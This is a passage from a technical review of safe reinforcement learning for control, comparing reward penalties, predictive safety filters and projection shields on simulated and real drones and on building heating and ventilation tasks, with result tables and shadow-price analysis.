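| Penalty $\beta = 0.01$ | 208.3 | 78.0% | 2.7 ms |
| Penalty $\beta = 0.1$ | 210.3 | 67.0% | 2.8 ms |
| Penalty $\beta = 1$ | 199.1 | 74.5% | 2.8 ms |
| Filter, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 212.6 | 0.23% | 14.6 ms |
| Filter, $\alpha = 1$ | 214.1 | 0.22% | 11.6 ms |
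| Filter, $\alpha = 10$ | 210.7 | 0.22% | 13.5 ms |
| Filter, $\alpha = 100$ | 202.4 | 0.22% | 12.6 ms |

The best penalised agents violated a constraint on about 300 times as many steps as the filtered agents. Episodes continued after a violation, so a drone that left the region after one second and never came back would add 200 violating steps. The 67% figure can therefore include many steps from a single departure. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had tried ending episodes at the first violation, but the unfiltered agents then failed to converge.

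Increasing the penalty did not always reduce violations, which were more frequent at $\beta = 1$ than at $\beta = 0.1$. Above 1, the agents did not converge. The threshold for a sufficient penalty doesn't explain this. A penalty of 0.1 per step is already several times what the drone gains by flying through the outer bends, although the limits on speed, tilt and rotation may have a higher shadow price. More likely, the larger penalty made the task harder to learn. At $\beta = 1$, a step outside the region can never score above zero, however well the drone follows the path, so an agent that spends most of its early training outside has little incentive to fly the figure-eight. CPO did not converge on this task either.

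The difference in return was small: 214.1 for the best filtered agents and 210.3 for the best penalised ones, with a standard deviation of about 14 in both cases. Every agent flew these tests with the filter on, and none violated a constraint. The penalised agents therefore represent Alshiekh and colleagues' suggestion of adding a shield only at deployment. (With the filter off, all of them violated constraints, and the return of the $\alpha = 0.1$ agents fell from 212.6 to 11.2.)

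Adding the filter only after training can also make the flight jerky. A policy trained without the filter may repeatedly issue commands that would break a limit, and the filter repeatedly corrects them, which engineers call chattering. On a measure of how abruptly the motor commands changed, agents trained with neither filter nor penalty scored 16.4, the filtered agents with $\alpha = 1$ scored 7.5, and the agents with $\beta = 0.1$ scored 4.7, so an ordinary penalty also reduced chattering.

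Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested the three changes separately. Filtering the actions had by far the largest effect on violations, while safe starting states markedly improved learning speed and final return. The correction penalty alone reduced violations but did not eliminate them. Part of the filtered agents' advantage in learning therefore came from better starting states, and a designer with a filter could give them to a penalised agent too.

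### Why the filter still let some violations through

A filter with a correct model should allow no violations, but 0.22% of training steps had one. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues attribute these to softened constraints. If a disturbance pushes the drone to a state from which no plan passes the check, a strict filter has no answer. Theirs allows a plan to exceed a limit by an amount $s$, at a price:

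$$\min\; \lVert u_0 - \mu \rVert^2 + c_1 s + c_2 s^2, \qquad s \ge 0.$$

If $c_1$ is large enough, the linear term acts as an exact penalty, meaning that the filter exceeds a limit only when no plan can stay within it. This shield therefore also contains a penalty, but the filter calculates it from the model's predictions before the drone acts. Softening the limits made training more efficient and allowed the later flights on the real drone to succeed.

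Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even small departures from the model can make a predictive filter fail. They propose a softened version of the filter's optimisation problem that always has a solution and, under its assumptions, steers the system back towards states where the strict filter works. A drone may need this kind of recovery if it starts in an unusual state. When Cesareo and colleagues started their drone much farther from its path than it had ever been in training, one version of their safety layer let it exceed the 60° tilt limit for up to three steps in a row. In the same test, an alternative method let the drone tip over, and violations lasted up to 27 steps.

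### Steps and seconds

In the first simulator, a training step took about five times as long with the filter as without it, because the filter had to solve an optimisation problem at each step. But the filtered agents needed fewer steps. The fastest of them ($\alpha = 10$) reached 80% of its final return in a seventh of the steps that the fastest penalised agent ($\beta = 0.01$) needed. The penalised agent also took 1.8 times as many steps to pass a return of 200.

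If an ordinary step takes $t$ milliseconds and the filter adds $f$, filtering saves time only when it cuts the number of steps by a factor of more than $1 + f/t$. Here $t = 2.7$ and $f = 10.8$, so the factor has to exceed 5. The filtered agent met this threshold early on, when it learned to fly reasonably well and reached 80% of its final return in about 30% less time. It was slower at refining the flight, and took 2.8 times as long overall to pass a return of 200.

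Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues prepared for the real drone with a slower simulator that reproduced the drone's internal software. A step without the filter took about 14.3 ms instead of 2.7 ms. A filtered step took about 16.3 ms, so the unfiltered agents were only 13% faster. They attribute the smaller gap to the slower simulator, but the filter also needed less computation than before. It looked ahead 10 steps instead of 20 and tracked 6 quantities instead of 12, using a linear model, and the time it added to each step fell from about 10 ms to about 2 ms. If it had still added 10 ms, filtered steps would have taken about 70% longer than unfiltered ones.

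A real drone that makes 50 decisions per second spends 20 ms on each step, whatever its computer is doing. A filter that finishes within that time adds no delay, so training that needs fewer steps takes less time. The filter's computing time matters most in fast simulators.

Other filters need much less computation. Many use a control barrier function, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and allow only actions that keep it from falling too fast near the edge. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) replaces the usual numerical solver with an explicit calculation, which considerably shortened training iterations and made it practical to train with several constraints at once. *CBF-RL* (2025) ran 4,096 simulated environments in parallel with a filter of this type, and its filtered agents converged quickly and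 stayed safe throughout training.

The number of training steps a filter saves varies by task. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a filter prevented violations on two tasks, Circle and Goal, but sped up learning less on Goal. The paper also proves that a filter does not lower the best achievable performance if it permits enough actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a simulated car learned to drift around bends faster and with higher rewards when it had a filter. Early in training, though, it still strayed so far from its path that many episodes ended prematurely, despite heavy corrections.

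### On the real drone

For the real flights, the Crazyflie had to trace a flat figure-eight twice in 15 seconds. The controllers made 25 decisions per second, so the highest possible return was 375. All of them had trained in the heavier simulator, with random variations in the physics and added noise. Each flew five times with the filter on.

| Training | Return on the real drone | Steps with a violation in training |
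|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 263.5 | 47.7% |
| Penalty $\beta = 1$ | 311.7 | 14.3% |
| Filter, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 314.2 | 11.9% |
| Filter, $\alpha = 1$ | 316.1 | 6.3% |
| Filter, $\alpha = 10$ | 305.5 | 2.7% |

The best filtered controller earned 20% more reward than the controller with neither filter nor penalty, but only 1.4% more than the one with a penalty of 1, which also flew more smoothly. So training with a penalty reduces performance only slightly if the filter stays on during flight.

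The violations in the table occurred in the simulator, where the filter was much less reliable than before. With $\alpha = 0.1$, its violation rate was close to that of the penalised controller. One likely reason is that the filter's guarantee does not cover model errors above a set bound, and its linear model sometimes exceeded that bound. The errors reached 0.127 on the combined scale that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used, but they regarded the largest as outliers and set the bound at the average error plus three standard deviations, or 0.052.

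The correction penalty seems to have compensated for this. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 10 lowered violations from 11.9% to 2.7%, whereas $\alpha$ had made no difference in the first simulator, where the model was accurate. An agent that loses reward for corrections learns to stay away from the limits, so a wrong prediction is less likely to make it cross one. However, the standard deviations were about as large as the averages, so this pattern could partly be due to chance.

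### A penalty of 1, a penalty of 1,000 and a built-in safe layer

A predictive filter must search for a new plan at every step. PS2-RL, a two-phase method from *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026), replaces this search with a backup policy trained in advance to return to safety.

The first phase starts from a small base set, such as the states close to a steady hover, where a simple controller provably keeps the drone safe. The backup policy learns to reach this set from other states. It receives a reward of $\gamma^N$ if it arrives after $N$ steps without a violation, and zero otherwise. For the drone, $\gamma$ was 0.99, so a safe arrival gave a reward of 0.61 after 50 steps and 0.37 after 100. The backup policy therefore learns to prioritise avoiding violations over arriving quickly.

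In the second phase, the backup policy stays fixed and a task policy learns with a safe layer attached to its output. At each step, the layer simulates the backup policy taking over immediately. For the drone, this simulation covers the next two seconds in 100 steps. The layer then calculates how changing the current action would alter the distance to the limit at each point of the simulated flight. Each point adds one inequality, and the layer executes the action that satisfies all of them and is nearest to the task policy's proposal. Gradients pass through the layer, so the task policy learns which proposals work well after the layer adjusts them.

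The guarantee holds for any task policy, even an untrained one, if the system starts in a state from which the backup policy can recover. The backup policy doesn't have to be good, because the layer simulates each recovery to check that it succeeds. A poor backup policy recovers from fewer states, which makes the layer more restrictive but no less safe.

Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL on two tasks whose reference paths deliberately leave the safe set. In the first, a simple vehicle tracks a wave that swings 2.5 metres to either side of the lane's centre, but it must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre. In the second, a simulated quadrotor tracks a vertical loop with a full flip, and the top of the loop is at 3.5 metres, above the 3-metre ceiling.

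The penalised agents used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, and lost either 1 or 1,000 points for every step outside the safe set. SAC with a Lagrangian penalty and CPO both had a cost limit of zero. Besides *CBF-RL*, the comparison included model predictive shielding, which switches to a recovery policy when the proposed action proves too risky in simulation. Each method used ten random seeds, with 1,000 test episodes per seed. The errors below are typical distances from the reference path in metres, averaged over the middle half of the seeds.

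| Method | Lane: safe episodes | Lane: sideways error | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 | 47.3% | 1.00 |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 | 99.9% | 1.14 |
| SAC with Lagrangian penalty | 30.0% | 0.52 | 58.6% | 1.94 |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 | 70.0% | 10.62 |
| *CBF-RL*, filter on | 100% | 1.75 | 100% | 3.71 |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 | 100% | 1.99 |
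| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 | 100% | 1.34 |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 | 100% | 0.59 |

The shadow price explains why the smaller penalty failed in the lane task. When the reference path is at its widest, a vehicle at the edge of the lane is 0.7 metres from it and loses about 7.6 points per step for the sideways error. The penalty for leaving the lane is only 1 point, so the optimal policy leaves. A penalty of 1,000 is more than 100 times the largest gain from leaving, and agents trained with it stayed in the lane in all 10,000 test episodes. They did so without any model, which makes this one of the best results for a fixed penalty.

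The penalty of 1,000 made the agents less accurate at following the wave. A vehicle that followed the wave perfectly within the lane, and drove along the edge whenever the wave went outside, would have an error of about 0.35 metres. One that drove straight down the middle would have an error of about 1.77 metres. The penalised agents had an error of 1.11 metres, roughly halfway between the two, while PS2-RL had an error of 0.53 metres. CBF-RL was safe but hardly followed the wave, with an error of 1.75 metres. A shield that guarantees safety can therefore be more cautious than a large penalty if its safe set is too small.

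On the drone, agents trained with a penalty of 1,000 crossed the ceiling in about one episode in a thousand, by at most 4 millimetres. PS2-RL never crossed it and halved the position error. Much of this gain came from the learned backup policy, which recovered from 69% of the test states just below the ceiling, compared with 36% for the hand-designed one, so the task policy could fly closer to the ceiling. Training with the layer also reduced the position error. When Yun and colleagues added the layer to a finished policy that had trained without any protection, the drone was equally safe, but its position error was 0.91 metres, compared with 0.50 for the best PS2-RL policy.

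These percentages describe finished policies, and the paper's results tables don't count violations during training. The layer prevents violations in the second phase. In the first phase, the backup policy learns by trial and error and can enter a forbidden state, which ends the episode. The drone's task policy also began as a copy of one that had learned to fly the loop with no safety mechanism, as did the penalised drones' policies. A designer would have to do this early training in a simulator.

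On a single graphics processor, the first phase of training took 14 minutes for the vehicle and 40 minutes for the drone, and the second took 4.35 hours for the vehicle and 12.75 hours for the drone. Once trained, the drone's policy and layer needed 0.62 ms per decision, far less than the 20 ms available. Requiring the drone to avoid two walls as well as the ceiling raised the number of inequalities from 110 to 312, but lengthened second-phase training by only 13%, and the drone still had no violations. Yun and colleagues give no timings for the penalised agents, so the slowdown caused by the layer is unknown.

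### Unequal knowledge and unequal tuning

Both studies gave the safety filter a model of the physics that the penalised agents lacked. In the first simulator, the filter's predictions were off by at most 0.021 in the tests that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used to set the error bound. PS2-RL used the simulator's own equations. A penalised agent had to learn the same physics through violations, so some of the difference in results comes from knowing the physics in advance.

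A designer who has a model can use it to build a filter, or to build a simulator and train a penalised agent there. The real Crazyflie controllers learned in simulation, so none of their training violations damaged a drone. The rate of training violations matters little for such a project. The filter mainly helps by preventing violations in flight, which it can also do for a policy trained with a penalty.

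The argument for filtering during training is stronger when the agent must learn on the real machine, but then the designer needs a good model before training starts. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues fitted their model of the real Crazyflie to data from flights by the baseline controllers with the filter off. In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) improve the filter's model during training, which removes much of the need for prior knowledge, but they still assume an initial controller that can collect the first data safely.

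Yun and colleagues also tuned the penalties less than some of the alternatives. They tried only two penalty values, one far below the reward lost by staying in the lane and one far above it. For *CBF-RL*, they tried six values of one setting and two of another. A penalty of 20 would have comfortably exceeded the lost reward and might have produced a vehicle that stayed in the lane and followed the wave more closely.

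PS2-RL achieved its perfect safety record in simulations that exactly followed the equations in its layer. This confirms that the method works as the proof says, but doesn't show how well it works when the model is wrong. Yun and colleagues list uncertain dynamics and hardware tests as future work. The filter used by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did allow for model error, but it still let more violations through when its model was less accurate.

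## Heating and ventilation: three treatments of one requirement

In the drone experiments, the safety filter had a model of the physics and the penalised agents did not. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) removed most of this imbalance in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* by giving every controller the same model of a simulated building and varying only how it handled the requirement to keep the temperature in each part of the building within a comfort band. A chilly office is a much milder violation than a crash, so we can also ask what meeting the requirement is worth.

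The task comes from the Smart Buildings Challenge, a competition at the 2026 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, in which a single controller has to run commercial buildings it has never seen. A building consists of zones, and each zone has a damper that regulates airflow and a coil that reheats the incoming air. Every five minutes, the controller sets the dampers, the coils and the central plant. Its loss for that step is

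$$0.6\,c + 0.2\,e + 0.2\,g,$$

where $e$ is the energy cost, $g$ the carbon emissions and $c$ the comfort loss. The comfort loss estimates the share of their productivity that occupants lose because a zone is outside its band. It grows in proportion to the deviation for the first 5 degrees and faster after that.

The competition therefore scores comfort with a fixed penalty of weight 0.6. A controller can treat comfort differently internally, and Chen and colleagues tested whether it should.

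### Planning with a soft or a hard constraint

The first controllers they compared don't learn a policy. They are planners, which predict each zone's temperature five minutes ahead with a heat balance,

$$T' = \frac{T + d + \gamma\,(G\,T_s + H)}{1 + \gamma G}.$$

Here $T$ is the current temperature, $T_s$ the temperature of the supply air, $G$ the airflow (expressed as the heat it carries per degree) and $H$ the heat from the coil in watts. The drift $d$ covers sunshine, people and heat loss through the walls, and $\gamma$ measures how quickly the zone responds to heat. The planner estimates $d$ and $\gamma$ from measurements as it runs.

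With a hard constraint, the planner picks the lowest-cost settings that it predicts will keep every zone within its band. If there are none, for example while a cold building warms up, it first minimises the deviation, then the cost. With a soft constraint, it minimises cost over all settings, adding $w$ for each degree a zone is outside its band.

Chen and colleagues ran both versions on 30 training scenarios (six buildings in five climates, for 30 days each) and on 48 new buildings. The simulator has no randomness, so the differences between versions aren't due to chance. The table gives average losses per step in thousandths, with the weights 0.6 and 0.2 already applied.

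| Constraint | Training: comfort | Training: energy and carbon | Training: total | New: comfort | New: energy and carbon | New: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.16 | 8.34 | 8.50 | 0.59 | 10.47 | 11.06 |
| Soft, $w = 100{,}000$ | 0.16 | 8.34 | 8.50 | 0.59 | 10.47 | 11.06 |
| Soft, $w = 10{,}000$ | 0.16 | 8.32 | 8.48 | 1.10 | 10.39 | 11.49 |
| Soft, $w = 3{,}000$ | 1.04 | 8.10 | 9.14 | 44.75 | 8.21 | 52.97 |
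| Soft, $w = 1{,}000$ | 137.5 | 4.64 | 142.2 | 629.0 | 1.89 | 630.9 |

The soft constraint gives the same results as the hard one when its weight is 100,000, as the theory of exact penalties predicts for any weight above the shadow price. With a weight of 1,000, the planner cuts energy use and carbon emissions in the training buildings by nearly half, but does so by almost entirely neglecting comfort. Some comfort loss remains even with the hard constraint, because it applies to predicted temperatures and because the plant can't always warm a zone in time.

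### The measured shadow price

These results allow a direct estimate of the shadow price of comfort. When the weight drops from 10,000 to 3,000 on the training buildings, the weighted comfort loss rises from 0.16 to 1.04. Dividing the increase by 0.6 gives the change in the comfort loss itself:

$$\Delta c = \frac{1.04 - 0.16}{0.6} \approx 1.47.$$

Energy and carbon fall by $8.32 - 8.10 = 0.22$. Each unit of comfort that the planner gives up therefore saves

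$$\frac{0.22}{1.47} \approx 0.15$$

units of weighted cost. The competition charges 0.6 for that unit, about four times what it saves, so keeping the zones comfortable is the better choice.

This figure is an average over one range of weights, and the trade-off changes with the weight. The same calculation between weights of 3,000 and 1,000 gives only about 0.015, so once zones are already uncomfortable, further discomfort saves very little. At the high end, the planner with a weight of 10,000 scored 0.2% better than the one with the hard constraint. The last small gain in comfort must therefore have worsened the rest of the competition score by slightly more than it improved the comfort part.

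If the competition gave comfort a weight below 0.15, a soft constraint would work better. Chen and colleagues checked this by rescoring the same runs with lower comfort weights. The planner with $w = 3{,}000$ beat the hard constraint by 1.8% at a comfort weight of 0.06, and the planner with $w = 1{,}000$ beat it by 28% at a comfort weight of 0.006. A hard constraint is wasteful when the designer would willingly accept some violations in return for lower costs, which is plausible for office temperatures and much less so for collisions.

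### A weight that failed in new buildings

A designer who tuned the soft constraint on the training buildings would choose $w = 10{,}000$, which has the lowest total there. On the 48 new buildings, that weight was 3.9% worse than the hard constraint. Most buildings were unaffected, and six were more than 1% worse. The average loss was 11.6% higher in Phoenix, 4.9% higher in Minneapolis and 3.8% higher in Fairbanks, but the same in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore.

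The heat balance shows how a weight can be enough for one zone and too small for another. With the airflow held fixed, one extra watt from the coil raises the next temperature by $\gamma/(1+\gamma G)$ degrees. Warming the zone by one degree therefore takes

$$\frac{1}{\gamma} + G$$

watts. Suppose each watt adds 1 to the planner's cost. A small office with $1/\gamma = 6{,}000$ and $G = 200$ needs 6,200 watts per degree, so a planner with a weight of 10,000 heats it. A hall that responds half as quickly needs 12,200 watts per degree, and the same planner leaves it cold. A planner with a hard constraint heats both.

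The planner also looks only one step ahead, so it compares the whole cost of that heat with five minutes of comfort, although the hall would stay warm for longer. A planner with a longer horizon would probably need a smaller weight.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the shadow price is higher in the new buildings. That is true of the weight the planner needs, measured in watts per degree, but in the competition's units the shadow price seems to be lower. In the new buildings, lowering the weight from 100,000 to 10,000 saves 0.08 and adds 0.85 of comfort loss, or about 0.09 saved per unit of comfort loss (though the figure of 0.15 comes from a different range of weights). The competition's own weight of 0.6 was high enough in both sets of buildings, and the difficulty was translating it into a weight for the planner.

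The failure doesn't occur in every new set of buildings. On the competition's hidden test buildings, the hard constraint and the soft constraint with $w = 10{,}000$ scored almost the same (0.01185 and 0.01184). A much larger weight would have been safe in all the buildings, but the planner would then behave as if it had a hard constraint, which the designer could have used without choosing a weight.

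### Three ways to train a policy

Chen and colleagues then replaced part of the planner with a policy trained with PPO. The policy set the airflow and reheat in each zone, while the search from the earlier experiments still chose the central settings. All the learners received the heat balance's predictions as inputs, including how far a zone was about to fall outside its band.

The fixed-penalty learner's reward was the negative of the competition's loss. The Lagrangian learner had the same reward, except that a multiplier scaled the comfort term. The multiplier started at 1 and rose whenever the average weighted comfort loss in a batch exceeded 0.0003 per step. The third learner had a shield that projected each zone's airflow and reheat onto the nearest pair that the heat balance predicted would keep the zone in its band. It had the same reward as the fixed-penalty learner, with no penalty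 for corrections.

The table shows how the policies performed in four held-out seven-day scenarios. Each cell gives the total loss per step, then the part due to comfort, both in thousandths.

| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian penalty | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3 / 21.9 | 93.2 / 21.3 | 61.4 / 0.14 |
| 400,000 | 49.9 / 5.7 | 46.6 / 2.2 | 43.7 / 0.10 |
| 1.2 million | 48.7 / 10.1 | 37.8 / 0.6 | 40.0 / 0.12 |
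| 3 million | 47.1 / 21.2 | 28.0 / 1.6 | 57.2 / 0.13 |

The first two rows are averages over three random seeds, and the last two come from two separate, longer runs of each treatment. With so few runs, small differences in total loss mean little. At 400,000 steps, the three seeds with projection ranged from 33 to 52, a range that includes the averages of both other treatments. The gap at 3 million steps is clearer, because the two Lagrangian runs ended at 21 and 35, while the two projected runs ended at 56 and 58.

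The differences in comfort are much larger. At the first evaluation, the penalised policies had about 150 times the comfort loss of the projected one. By the competition's formula, occupants under the penalised policies were losing between 3 and 4% of their productivity. About half of the penalised learners' early improvement came from learning to keep zones within their bands. The projected learner had almost no room to improve on this and spent the same period reducing energy use and carbon emissions.

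The later rows matter more for an agent trained in a simulator than for one trained in a real building. Each step covers five minutes, so 50,000 steps take about half a year in a single building and 3 million take more than 28 years. An agent trained in a real building would never reach the last row, and projection is clearly the best treatment for the steps it would complete. In a simulator, 400,000 steps took about an hour and a half on 16 processor cores, and no one is harmed by discomfort during training.

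All three policies scored much worse than the planners. On the hidden test buildings, policies trained for 1.2 million steps scored 0.0585 with the fixed penalty, 0.0499 with projection and 0.0354 with the Lagrangian penalty, while the planner with a hard constraint scored 0.0119. A company that has this heat balance would do better to plan with it than to train any of the three policies.

### A sufficient penalty that did not work

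The learner with the fixed penalty never learned to meet the comfort requirement, although its penalty weight of 0.6 was about four times the shadow price. Its comfort loss fell at first, then rose, and was back at its starting level after 3 million steps.

Saving energy doesn't explain this. After 3 million steps, the loss from energy and carbon alone was 25.9 with the fixed penalty and 26.4 with the Lagrangian penalty. The fixed-penalty policy saved 0.5 but lost 19.6 in comfort. It would have earned a far higher training reward by acting like the Lagrangian policy, so the failure was in learning.

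Chen and colleagues suggest that the shared reward was the cause. All zones in a building receive one reward per step, so if one of 50 zones gets too cold, its mistake is a small part of the signal its policy learns from. The multiplier makes the comfort term larger. It reached between 19 and 30 after 400,000 steps and ended at 61 in one run and 50 in the other. But it enlarges every zone's comfort loss, so it can't help the learner tell which zone made the mistake. It may have helped mainly by giving comfort more weight than energy.

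A simpler test would have been a fixed penalty 30 times larger. According to the theory, training with it would have had nearly the same optimal policy, and the larger penalty might have been easier to learn from. Chen and colleagues tried only one fixed weight, so their results don't show whether the Lagrangian learner did better because its penalty adapted or just because it was larger.

The multiplier hardly adapted in the downward direction. Its step size was 20, so at a comfort loss of 0.021 per step, each update added

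$$20 \times (0.021 - 0.0003) \approx 0.41.$$

A batch with perfect comfort lowered the multiplier by only 0.006, so it took about 70 such batches to offset one bad one. The training loss fell below the limit only in batches that simulated an almost empty building, so the multiplier kept rising.

The Lagrangian policy had the lowest total loss, but it did not meet its comfort limit in the held-out scenarios. Its comfort loss there rose from twice the limit after 1.2 million steps to about five times the limit after 3 million, while its comfort loss in training continued to fall. The agent trained on only six scenarios, so it may have been adapting to those buildings at the expense of others.

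### Why the projected policy may have got worse

From about 1.3 million steps onwards, the projected policy's energy and carbon costs rose in both runs, while its comfort loss stayed the same. Chen and colleagues ruled out three explanations. The costs also rose in the training scenarios, so the held-out buildings weren't the cause. The optimiser had been restarted at 1.2 million steps, but the rise was gradual and didn't begin at the restart. The policy also became less random throughout training, so extra exploration wasn't wasting energy. Chen and colleagues leave the cause open, but suggest that the learner may be crediting the action it proposed when the building received a different one.

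One consequence is action aliasing, which also affected the safety layer in the room with two heaters. If a zone needs a reheat setting of at least 0.4 to stay within its band, proposals of 0.1 and 0.3 both become 0.4 and receive the same reward. At a corner of the safe region, where two limits meet, all the proposals in a wedge-shaped area become the single action at that corner.

Many learning algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate the future reward that follows from a state or an action. Two aliased proposals lead to the same reward and next state, so a perfect critic of actions must give them the same value. Its estimates are then flat in the direction that leads back to the safe region, so following their slope doesn't guide the agent back. Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic.

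Projection does more damage inside the policy than in the environment, because it removes the useful part of the gradient at every update, as the safety layer's formula showed. If the projection is part of the environment, an imperfect critic may still have some slope in the right direction, because a neural network rarely learns a perfectly flat surface. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements produce identical updates if the policy is random and the critic values only states, as in A2C (advantage actor-critic). PPO usually has this kind of critic too, but their proofs don't cover it.

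The shield aliased actions from the first step of training, so aliasing alone doesn't explain why costs rose only after 1.3 million steps. The policy's falling randomness may have contributed. A policy with widely scattered proposals often tries safe settings and learns what they cost. If its proposals narrow to a small area beyond a corner of the safe region, the shield executes that corner every time, and the agent no longer discovers that another mix of airflow and reheat would use less energy. This is speculation, but recording how often the shield intervened in each run would be an easy check.

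### Remedies for action aliasing

A correction penalty distinguishes between aliased proposals. If the penalty is proportional to the square of the correction, the proposal of 0.1 incurs nine times the penalty of the proposal of 0.3, so the agent has a reason to move towards 0.4.

Two other remedies apply when the projection is part of the policy. One adds the squared correction to the policy's loss. This pulls an unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe region but never further inside, and it ignores corrections at later steps. Markgraf and colleagues introduced the other, which trains an additional critic to estimate all the future corrections that follow from a proposal. The policy can then learn to move well inside the safe region if that avoids later corrections.

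They compared the remedies on four tasks. In one, the agent controls a battery and a heat pump to keep a building between 18 and 24 °C at low cost. The table shows average returns over seven training runs per method for TD3 (twin-delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm with a deterministic policy. Returns closer to zero are better. For each remedy, the table shows the result with the best of four weights.

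| Task | In the environment, no remedy | In the environment, correction penalty | In the policy, no remedy | In the policy, added loss | In the policy, extra critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

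Without a remedy, putting the projection in the policy was worse on every task except the pendulum, and several runs failed to converge. Adding a remedy gave it the best return on three of the four tasks. Putting the projection in the policy also made training take 3.5 to 12.5 times as long, because the learner had to differentiate through the projection at each update. A correction penalty added no measurable time. The best-of-four selection makes all the remedies look somewhat better than they are, and returns varied a lot from one test to the next.

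In the building task, the correction penalty lowered TD3's return at every weight. With A2C, which is more similar to PPO, it cut corrections from about 17 to 2 per day but raised the return only from −14.1 to −13.4. A correction penalty might therefore have helped the projected learner in Chen and colleagues' experiment very little, even if aliasing caused the learner's decline.

The designer must also tune the weight of a correction penalty. With A2C on the pendulum, the return was −177 without a penalty, −25 with a weight of 0.5 and −156 with a weight of 2. In the navigation task, where the best route runs close to obstacles, every weight made A2C worse. At the highest weight, the shield intervened about 100 times per episode instead of 57. This fits the earlier conflicting results, in which punishing corrections helped drones that only had to hover but hurt an agent whose best path passed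 near a moving robot.

### Alternatives to projection

Projection is only one way to enforce a comfort band. Masking prevents the agent from proposing unsafe actions, so no aliasing occurs. Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones gives all unsafe proposals the same expected outcome, which is a more extreme form of aliasing. But it also gives the agent experience throughout the safe region, whereas projection only adds experience at the edge.

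Krasowski and colleagues were the first to compare all three methods on common control tasks, using a pendulum and a quadrotor. To do this, they had to devise a version of masking for continuous actions. They calculated a safe set in advance, so during training the shield only had to check whether every possible next state was inside it. All three methods kept the system safe. Replacement performed best on average over five learning algorithms, despite being comparatively simple to build.

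Both tasks reward the agent for settling in the middle of the safe set, so experience near the edge is of little use. In a building, the cheapest setting is often the one that just keeps a zone within its band, so projection may suit heating better than balancing. Chen and colleagues tested no other kind of shield, so the late decline could be specific to projection.

### When a shield costs no performance

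*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a shield need not reduce the performance an agent can eventually reach, which may seem to contradict the late decline. The proof assumes a perfect filter $\phi$. In every state of the safe set, this filter executes a safe action whatever the agent proposes, and it leaves the proposal unchanged if it is already safe.

The proof compares the best value available to an agent behind the filter with the best value available to an agent that chooses only among safe actions:

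$$\sup_{a \in A}\big\{r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big\} = \sup_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\big\{r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big\}.$$

In each case, the next state $s'$ follows from the executed action. The two sides are equal because the filter maps all proposals onto exactly the set of safe actions. In the reheat example, proposals from 0 to 1 become settings from 0.4 to 1, so every safe setting is still available. Aliasing doesn't affect the equality, since it only means that several proposals share the same value. An optimal policy for the filtered problem, used with the same filter, therefore earns as much as the best policy that never violates the constraint.

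Keeping a building comfortable uses more energy than letting it become uncomfortable, with or without a shield, and this result doesn't change that. An overcautious filter increases energy use further. If it required a reheat setting of 0.5, the agent could never use 0.4, which is also safe and uses less energy.

The theorem also assumes that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time, and its convergence result covers only algorithms that would converge without a filter, which PPO with a neural network is not guaranteed to do. In the building, the projection changed whenever the controller updated its estimate of the heat balance, and when it found no safe action, it let the policy's action through unaltered. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the decline that Chen and colleagues observed, in which PPO moved away from a policy that was good with the shield in place.

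The experiments in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* used a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or drive fast around a circle between walls. A perfect filter is impractical to compute exactly for a system this complex, so the researchers trained a fallback policy to avoid collisions and built two approximate filters from it. One used a network's estimate of whether the car was still safe. The other simulated the fallback policy for up to 100 steps and allowed an action only if the car could stop without a collision.

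Over five seeds, the filter that used the simulation allowed no violations on either task. The filter that used only the network allowed some, but fewer than either unfiltered method, CPO or SAC. SAC had no penalty, but its episodes ended at a violation. Both filtered agents matched or exceeded the final returns of the unfiltered ones, and on the circle task the agent with the simulation did clearly better than all the others.

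These counts cover only the training of the task policy, which lasted 100,000 steps on one task and 150,000 on the other. The fallback policy had already trained for 2 million steps, and it presumably had many collisions while learning to recognise them. If those steps took place on a real car, the filter would save nothing until later tasks, which can all reuse it as long as the car and the obstacles it must avoid remain the same.

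## What happens when the shield is removed after training

A policy that commits no violations while shielded may have learned to act safely, or it may rely entirely on the shield to prevent them. The difference matters if a designer wants to train with a shield in the laboratory and deploy the policy on hardware that can't run one, or if the shield might fail in use.

### How an agent comes to rely on its shield

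Suppose the wheeled robot gets more reward the sooner it reaches the end of its corridor, and a predictive filter always brakes it at the last safe moment. The best policy is then to accelerate in every state. The robot drives as fast as the filter allows and stops just short of the wall. If the filter is removed, the same policy drives the robot into the wall at full speed.

Training did not penalise this robot for the shield's corrections, so it had no incentive to learn when to brake. It also never experienced a state beyond its last braking point, so its network's estimates for such states are guesses.

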